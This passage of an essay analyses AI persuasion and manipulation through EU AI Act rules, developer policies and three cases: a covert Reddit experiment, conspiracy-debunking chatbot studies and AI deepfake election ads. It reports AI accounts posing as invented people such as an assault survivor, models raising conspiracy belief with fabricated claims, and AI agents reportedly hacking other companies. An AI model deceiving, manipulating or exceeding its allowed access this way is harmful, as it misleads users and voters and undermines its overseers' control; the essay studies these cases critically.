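| On the manipulative or harmful side | On the permitted side | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam | A chatbot sometimes invents facts, despite warnings and safeguards, outside sensitive contexts | Whether deception is the system's technique or an accident |
| A seller secretly reads customers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy | A company analyses emotions to improve its support, and customers know | Concealment, and whose interests the system serves |
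| A wellbeing chatbot leads users to exercise without rest or water | A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | Likely harm |
| A companion app makes users dependent on it and risks suicidal behaviour | A companion app is appealing and engaging but isn't likely to create unhealthy dependence | Likely harm |

The chatbot for smokers is the most surprising of these examples. The Commission accepts that it uses subliminal techniques, but considers the discomfort of quitting temporary and outweighed by the benefit to users' health. This is close to the view that only harm makes manipulation wrong. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy would first ask whether the smokers had agreed to it. The Commission does consider consent in another example, a language course that openly uses subliminal techniques on learners who have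 chosen them, and doesn't regard that course as manipulative.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. The authorities don't need to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since the law treats these people as less able to protect themselves. They must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Commission gives as examples a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and an algorithm that aims predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes.

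The Commission explicitly excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, so that provision doesn't cover the match-day message. Exploiting loneliness might still break Article 5(1)(a). If the software had singled out residents with dementia instead, Article 5(1)(b) would be relevant, but an authority would still need evidence of serious harm.

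### Why a wrongful message can be lawful

A guilt appeal can wrong Elena through process harm alone, whatever she does next, whereas Article 5 bans it only if it also has, or is likely to have, a serious outcome. The difference makes sense because a company facing a fine of 7 percent of its turnover needs to be able to predict what will incur it, and people disagree about when an appeal to guilt becomes excessive. But this also means a company can send thousands of people messages that each do a small wrong, and no single result may be serious enough to trigger the ban.

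A message that Article 5 doesn't prohibit may still break another law. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even if they don't cause significant harm. But it protects people as buyers, so it would help the lonely customer with the unwanted subscription more than a voter. The EU also has rules on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, and its Digital Services Act forbids manipulative design on online platforms.

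The AI Act has a separate category of high-risk systems, which includes those intended to influence the outcome of a referendum or how people vote. The stadium chatbot seems to belong there, so its provider would have to manage risks and keep technical documentation. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

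Fake residents are a harder case for the law than they were for the ethical tests. When the European Commission consulted the public in 2025, some respondents wanted it to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which reviews the banned practices, lists this among the suggestions that did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban. Inventing Tom from Mill Lane is therefore not enough to break Article 5. The agency would have to use him in a way that met all of the article's conditions.

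### Labelling duties and their dates

The labelling duties in Article 50 are easier to enforce because they don't depend on harm.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
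| Organisations that use such systems | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The stadium chatbot must therefore not pass for a human. The thirty accounts are hard to reconcile with the first duty if the software answers residents by itself. The duty to label text on matters of public interest has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. The agency might avoid the label by having an employee approve each post.

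None of these duties requires the company to tell Elena that the chatbot's goal is to get her to vote yes, or that it chose a message because she seemed lonely. The law therefore requires the kind of label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but not the fuller disclosure that weakened the chatbot's influence. However, the Commission points out that a labelled chatbot can still break Article 5, and that leaving a deepfake unlabelled may itself be a deceptive technique.

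### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The AI Act places further duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four systemic risks and keep them acceptable: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The Commission also named harmful manipulation when enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

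The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists persuasion as a means, along with deception and personalised targeting. This is broader than Article 5, because a change in beliefs is enough and the means needn't be deceptive. A model that could persuade millions of people with accurate but one-sided arguments might therefore be a risk under the code, even if each conversation was lawful. But the code is about what a model could do on a very large scale, so it offers little guidance on a vote in one town.

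OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code and Meta refused, but the duties behind the code are mandatory. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

### A right not to be manipulated

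Cass Sunstein has proposed a more general moral right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2021), he argues that people with very different moral theories should accept this right. Kantians can object that manipulation fails to respect people's agency, and those who care about welfare can object that it replaces people's choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about those people's lives.

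Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right, because "manipulation" is vague and a general ban would cover far too much. Lying isn't generally illegal either. He would start by banning specific practices in which manipulation amounts to theft. For example, a website that hides a monthly charge behind a confusing button takes people's money without their real agreement. This approach works well for the shopping chatbot but less well for the stadium, since it is a stretch to say that the company stole Elena's vote.

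The main objection to such a right is that it threatens free speech. Political speeches are full of appeals to guilt, fear and pride, and an official with the power to punish manipulative speech would be tempted to use it against political opponents. American courts have taken this worry seriously. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content.

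The objection is strong against a general right that covers political argument, but much weaker against Sunstein's narrower proposal, because hidden charges contribute nothing to public debate. Article 5's harm threshold is a similar compromise. It keeps officials out of most political arguments, but it also means the guilt appeal is probably legal.

### What developers forbid

Developers can forbid what the law permits. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a usage policy for customers and a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's behaviour document is the *Model Spec* (2025, October version), and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which added a threshold for harmful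 manipulation in September 2025, covers dangerous capabilities rather than individual answers.

| Developer | How it separates persuasion from manipulation | One-sided writing at a user's request | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly by targeting: whether content exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group | Allowed as general political content, but not for political campaigning | The usage policy forbids deceit, impersonation and election interference |
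| Anthropic | By method: whether an appeal is accurate and relevant, or exploits a weakness | Allowed, sometimes with a note that the text is one-sided | The usage policy forbids election misinformation and fake grassroots campaigns |
| Google DeepMind | By capability and scale: whether a model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | The threshold doesn't deal with this | A separate Google policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes |

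OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. Customers and users can override many defaults, including some about balance in political discussions, but nobody outside the company can override the highest rules. In the February 2025 version, these included one against helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October version, OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Under such rules, a model could write a rousing speech in favour of the stadium but should refuse to write a message designed for lonely newcomers.

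Targeting is easier to recognise than manipulation but is an imperfect proxy for it. Every resident receives the same guilt appeal, so a rule about targeting would not cover it unless the number of recipients made it "scaled". Such a rule could also stop a campaign from telling wheelchair users, accurately and openly, how they would get into the stadium.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 avoids these difficulties by forbidding political campaigning and lobbying altogether. The property company could not use OpenAI's models for its campaign even if every message were as fair as the one about rent and queues. The rule would also stop residents who oppose the stadium and can't afford an agency from using the models to campaign. A student could still ask for a one-sided essay about the stadium.

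Anthropic's constitution is closer to the philosophical tests. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. This is almost Noggle's ideal for emotions. Under this rule, Adam's story would be acceptable if his case is typical, but the guilt appeal would not be. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which resembles Breakey's sunlight test.

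These standards cover what Claude itself says to people. A persuasive essay that a user asks for isn't a sincere assertion by Claude, so it doesn't count as lying, and Claude decides whether to help by weighing the likely harm and benefit. That is reasonable for debating practice but less comfortable when the user plans to send the essay to 8,000 voters, who don't know that anyone asked for only one side. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't have it manipulate users against those users' interests, for example through false urgency. It is debatable whether a guilt appeal about a stadium goes against Elena's interests, so this protection shares some of the weakness of the law's harm threshold.

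Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably be expected as a result. A model far below that threshold can still bully Elena. The threshold helps a developer decide what safeguards a new model needs, but it is nearly useless to an assessor judging a single campaign.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it isn't the reason the company's current models behave as they do.

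### OpenAI's decision about persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, in its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to test models for severe dangers. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The revised framework concentrates on dangers that could cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

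The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that stopping seemed a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because the damage a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it, on whom and for what, and a usage policy can account for that better than a laboratory test. But investigators usually find an influence operation after it has started, and a usage policy can't measure how much more persuasive the next model is. Usage policies and laboratory tests work best together. OpenAI may not be able to separate them for long, because the Code of Practice it signed requires developers to assess harmful manipulation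 as a systemic risk.

### Enforcement and compliance

There is little evidence yet of how well any of these rules work. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but according to the Commission's 2026 review, the rules for enforcing it would start only on 2 August 2026, and countries were still choosing the responsible authorities. The review also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, and around two thirds of those, roughly 750, either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to check against it. These figures don't show how common illegal manipulation is, because the reports were mostly brief summaries of news stories from around the world and covered all the banned practices.

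In September 2026, the Danish digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Article 5 also bans most emotion recognition at work, so the telemarketing inspections may not have examined sales tactics. The first test of the Commission's own powers concerns hacking by AI agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such cases.

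Developers' compliance with their own rules is easier to test, because anyone with access to a model can try it. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 percent on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on OpenAI's, but GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Each developer's own model was the judge, which may have inflated the scores, and newer models have since replaced both. To find out whether the stadium's model would write the message for lonely newcomers, an assessor should ask it to several times, in different wordings, and keep the answers.

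## Three cases assessed from start to finish

Because the stadium campaign is imaginary, the assessor could have any fact they needed. In real cases some facts are missing, and much of the assessor's work is deciding how much each missing fact matters.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose older posts Dönmez and Falenska studied. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that they used dozens of accounts to measure whether AI could change people's minds, and that they reviewed the comments before posting them. *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* (The Express Tribune) reports more than 1,700 comments. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical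 experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

The accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that the AI also tailored its arguments to users' earlier Reddit posts.

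The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, but said the subject mattered so much to society that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind".

The moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025. They called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, and filed a formal complaint asking the university to block publication of the results. The university at first stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then told 404 Media that the results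 would not be published and that it was investigating the researchers' methods. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

This sponsor was unusual because it apparently had no stake in which opinions prevailed. The researchers tried to change people's minds only to get a measurement. That removes the suspicion of propaganda, but it does little for the people they argued with, whose opinions on serious subjects they used as test material.

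Whether a machine can intend anything hardly matters here, because people read the comments and chose to post them. The comments were manipulative on three counts under the hidden-influence test, because members didn't know who was speaking, why, or that the argument drew on their own old posts. They were also trickery by the researchers' own standard, because the researchers knew the survivor didn't exist.

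An individual comment could still have contained a good argument. A rough test is to remove the invented identity and see what is left. An argument about tax policy would be just as strong, but a comment that begins with the writer's own assault would be much weaker, because testimony is evidence. If a reader starts at even odds on some claim about how survivors react, and reasonably lets one survivor's account double those odds, she goes from 50 to 67 percent. That whole increase depends on the account of a person who doesn't exist. Inventing the identities therefore breaks the duty against lying, even if everything else in the comments was accurate.

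The largest gap is the measured effect, because the results were withheld and no outsider can review them properly. The obvious measure, the number of deltas that posters awarded, would show only how often someone reported changing their view. It would not show how long the change lasted or how the exchange affected the many people who read it without replying.

The researchers had two possible excuses, and they didn't stress the one based on consent. People go to this forum to have their views challenged, so they may have consented to persuasion, but only by other people and under published rules that banned undisclosed AI and automated accounts. Someone who asks for counterarguments hasn't agreed that a stranger may search their past posts for the best approach, or invent a rape to make a point.

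Their stated excuse, that the question was important, has some force because so little evidence on AI persuasion comes from outside paid experiments. Asking each person's permission just before each comment would have ruined the test. But the moderators could have asked members to opt in to a few months in which some unidentified accounts would be AI. Dönmez and Falenska partly answered the question using old posts and paid judges, so nobody argued with an AI without knowing it. Testing whether AI can change minds on a real forum also didn't require an AI to pose as a trauma counsellor. Accounts with no biography would have been enough, so the defence fails for the false identities, the worst part of the experiment, even if it succeeds for the rest.

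Researchers who study technology companies were among the critics. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, though their title shows that they don't want such research to stop. The university's decision about the results is harder to judge. It denies the researchers a reward and respects the moderators' request, but it also means that nobody can properly use the knowledge gained by deceiving members, which was the only thing that might have outweighed the wrong.

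The 1,700 comments are few for a forum of that size, and the damage to public debate comes from what the disclosure revealed. A real survivor who posts there now may have to prove that she exists, and the people harmed include many who never read any of the comments.

The experiment most clearly broke the forum's own rules, which volunteers enforce. The EU's ban on manipulation took effect only near the end of the experiment, and its labelling requirement for chatbots more than a year later. The moderators had forbidden exactly what the experiment did, but an assessor who checked only laws and developers' policies would have found few breaches.

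### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that corrections usually fail because they are too weak and too general. In their experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point over three rounds, while a control group talked with a chatbot about something unrelated. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

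Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who began at 80 would end at around 64, still more convinced than not. The effect was still there two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories not discussed in the conversation also fell.

The study, published in *Science*, originally reported 2,190 participants. In 2026 the journal published an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. Their reanalysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating it. The corrected data archive, which they released in September 2026, bases the main analyses on 2,044 people. It also shows that only the smaller of the two experiments,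 with 748 people after screening, included the follow-ups at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts is more limited than the full sample size suggests.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, reports that the effect also persists when participants think they are talking to a human. This last result matters for the ethics because it suggests that people weren't simply deferring to a machine.

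This comes close to a textbook case of rational persuasion. The model gave reasons that responded to what each person had said, and people could reject them, as many did. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts for *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* and found that resistance was strongest among those most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

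The content was also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Arguing for a true conclusion doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards and allowed to lie made clearly false claims 11.8 percent of the time even when it was arguing against a conspiracy theory. A human checked the claims in the first case and an automated system in the second, but the gap is wide enough to show that accuracy depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

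The main reason for unease about the method is that, in those later experiments, models could raise belief in conspiracies about as well as lower it. One participant was 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the idea with fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. The results for three newer models follow.

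| Model | Rise in belief when promoting the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

Claude made roughly half as many false claims as the other two models and was at least as persuasive, so fact-checking a model's claims is a poor way to judge how much it can mislead people.

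Truth seems to have some advantage. In the experiment with the unguarded model, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. But people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them, and those who trusted AI most at the start were the easiest to move in either direction. A sponsor spreading a conspiracy theory would therefore find its best audience among people who already trust AI, though frequent users were somewhat harder to move.

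The original dialogues need little justification. Participants saw a consent screen saying that participation was voluntary and that researchers might share their data without identifying details. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the studies as minimal-risk. An assessor would still want to know whether participants understood in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds. If they didn't, part of the influence was hidden until the chatbot began to disagree.

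Wardle and colleagues raise two further risks. The first is that some people who resist may end up more convinced than before, which an average can hide. If belief falls by 20 points in 80 people out of 100 and rises by 10 in the other 20, the average still falls by 14. The second is to privacy, because people reveal personal things in the transcripts when they explain what they believe. The corrected archive leaves out free text and includes a warning that unusual combinations of answers might still identify someone.

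The hardest objection to answer comes from Dowding's condition that persuaders be willing to change their own minds, which a chatbot instructed to debunk can't meet. In the 2026 experiments, an automated check rated 91 percent of the participants' theories false and 2 percent true, so a chatbot that argued against every theory would be arguing against a true one in about one of every fifty conversations. Instructing it to assess the theory first, and to concede when the evidence is good, would fix this with little downside.

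The problem grows when events are recent. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to theories about events still in progress, when official accounts may turn out to be wrong. A chatbot that confidently defends the first official version could mislead people without anyone intending it.

No rule discussed so far clearly forbids the dialogues, but a crude rule against targeting might forbid them because the model wrote something different for each believer.

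### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the advertisements. The multiple is so large mainly because spending in 2024 was very low. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 that year.

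The most detailed figures come from the same group's running count. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October the group had identified 220 videos made at least partly with AI, backed by more than $137 million in spending, and that more than 70 percent carried no disclosure. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) explains that the researchers find the videos by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having their own staff look for signs of AI.

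This method misses some advertisements, probably more often those without disclaimers, because a disclaimer makes an advertisement easier to find. About 154 of the 220 videos (70 percent) had no disclaimer. If the researchers overlooked another 100 such videos, the undisclosed share would be 79 percent.

Neither the spending nor the undisclosed share measures deception, because the totals combine very different uses of AI.

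| Use of AI | Example | What a viewer might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for stock footage | A generated handshake | That a camera filmed it, which seldom matters |
| Cartoon | Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt in comic-book scenes | Very little |
| Realistic deepfake | An opponent delivering a speech he never gave | That he said it, and said it that way |

A campaign that uses an AI-generated picture of a handshake instead of a stock photo doesn't deceive anyone about anything they care about. Advertisers have used actors and staged scenes for decades. A generated or staged image can mislead if it serves as evidence, for example when a generated crowd illustrates a claim about how many people came to a rally. Otherwise, failing to label the image as AI-generated is a small fault, and an assessor shouldn't put it in the same category as a deepfake.

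The best-known deepfake came from the Texas Senate race between Republican Ken Paxton and Democrat James Talarico. Rogelberg describes Paxton's advertisement, in which an AI-generated copy of Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives a monologue about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Talarico responded, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." The advertisement is separate from the video that researchers connected to a Russia-linked group in October.

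Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that the monologue drew on Talarico's real remarks but changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. Paxton's defenders could therefore argue that it conveyed what Talarico believes. By Tarsney's test, the advertisement moves viewers away from the truth about whether Talarico gave this speech, but it might move some viewers closer to the truth about his views on gender if the remarks were typical of him and the missing context changed little. Checking those two conditions would require the full original remarks.

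Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotations on their own. Her advice was tactical, but it also suggests an ethical test, which is to compare the deepfake with a plain advertisement that plays the original clips. The deepfake adds only things that didn't happen, such as the crayon, the altered words and Talarico delivering them all in one go. The campaign knew this, so the deepfake is trickery by the campaign's own standard unless the campaign expected viewers to see it as a parody.

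Parody is a real defence. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University, interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), places AI parodies in a centuries-old tradition of political satire. The crayon looks like a joke, but Axios describes the advertisement as realistic. A satirist who wants the audience to get the joke has little reason to make the speech convincing. A test of what ordinary viewers thought they had watched would be useful evidence.

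There is no good measurement of how the advertisement affected the vote. Brennen notes that political advertisements don't usually change minds about candidates, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that AI advertisements may backfire. Spending is a particularly bad guide to the advertisement's effect, because Paxton posted the deepfake on X, where sharing and news coverage cost him nothing. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that Paxton himself spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with his party, while the race as a whole took in over $112 million.

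A voter who takes the footage as real is left with a false belief about a candidate just before voting. Talarico is also wronged because he loses control of his own words, and he would have a complaint even if no voter believed the video. Tests for manipulation miss his complaint because they cover only effects on the person being influenced. Labeling the video as synthetic doesn't fully resolve it either. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that bad feelings about a public figure can persist in people who know the video is synthetic.

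Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the main harm to public debate is that politicians can now dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Talarico's denial was true, but a candidate caught on a real recording could use the same words. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, expects some voters to stop believing anything. The partisan imbalance in who used the technology in 2026 shouldn't affect the judgement of any single advertisement. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor, drew wide criticism a year earlier for AI-made advertisements about Zohran Mamdani, his opponent for mayor of New York.

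US federal law doesn't require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, though some did so voluntarily, as Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports. Many states require labels on potentially deceptive deepfakes but are more lenient towards obvious satire, which gives campaigns a reason to call their deepfakes satire. When New York Democrats asked officials to investigate a Republican's unlabelled advertisement, the Republican said it was satire.

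### The verdicts compared

The table leaves out the stand-ins for stock footage, which pass nearly every test. The row on EU law applies Article 5's standard to all three cases, although the law may not cover them.

| Framework | Reddit experiment | Conspiracy dialogues | Talarico deepfake | Fact that would change a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Probably not | Manipulation, for viewers who think it is real | Participants in the dialogues had no idea of the chatbot's aim |
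| Trickery, by the influencer's own standard | Yes | No | Yes | Paxton's campaign expected viewers to see a parody |
| Duty against lying | Broken by the identities | Kept | Broken, unless it is plainly satire | Tests show that viewers recognised the satire |
| What people would endorse after careful study | Depends on the comment | Passes when the theory is false | Fails on what he said, unclear on what he believes | Talarico's full remarks show what the editing changed |
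| Consent | Only to arguments from people | Given | None | Forum members had opted in to unidentified AI accounts |
| Harm | Unknown | Probably a benefit overall | Unknown | Many resisters became more convinced of their theory |
| Public debate | Fails | Mostly passes, though the chatbot couldn't concede | Fails | The chatbot was free to agree with a good objection |
| EU Article 5 standard | Probably not met | Not met | Probably not met | Someone suffered significant harm as a result |
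| Local rules | Broke the forum's rules | An ethics committee classed it as minimal-risk | Depends on the state | The advertisement carried the label its state required |

The frameworks agree most about false identity. An invented survivor and an invented speech fail almost every test of how the influence worked, and no plausible finding about their effects would justify them. The tests for pressure don't help in assessing any of the three cases, because nothing known about the cases suggests that anyone found it unpleasant to refuse.

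The three cases differ when a framework requires a bad result. The case with the weakest objection against it is the only one whose effect has been measured well, and the effects of the other two remain unknown. An assessor who relied on harm alone would have to suspend judgement about the Reddit experiment indefinitely, because the university has withheld the evidence. An assessor who looked only at the process could condemn the experiment at once, but could not tell whether it deserved a warning or something much more serious.

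The criteria conflict less sharply over the dialogues. Accuracy, consent and benefit count in their favour, but Dowding's condition counts against them because the chatbot's conclusion was fixed before the conversation began. That seems a minor fault when the theory is that the Earth is flat, but it would be the main one if a government ran the same chatbot and chose which theories to call conspiracies.
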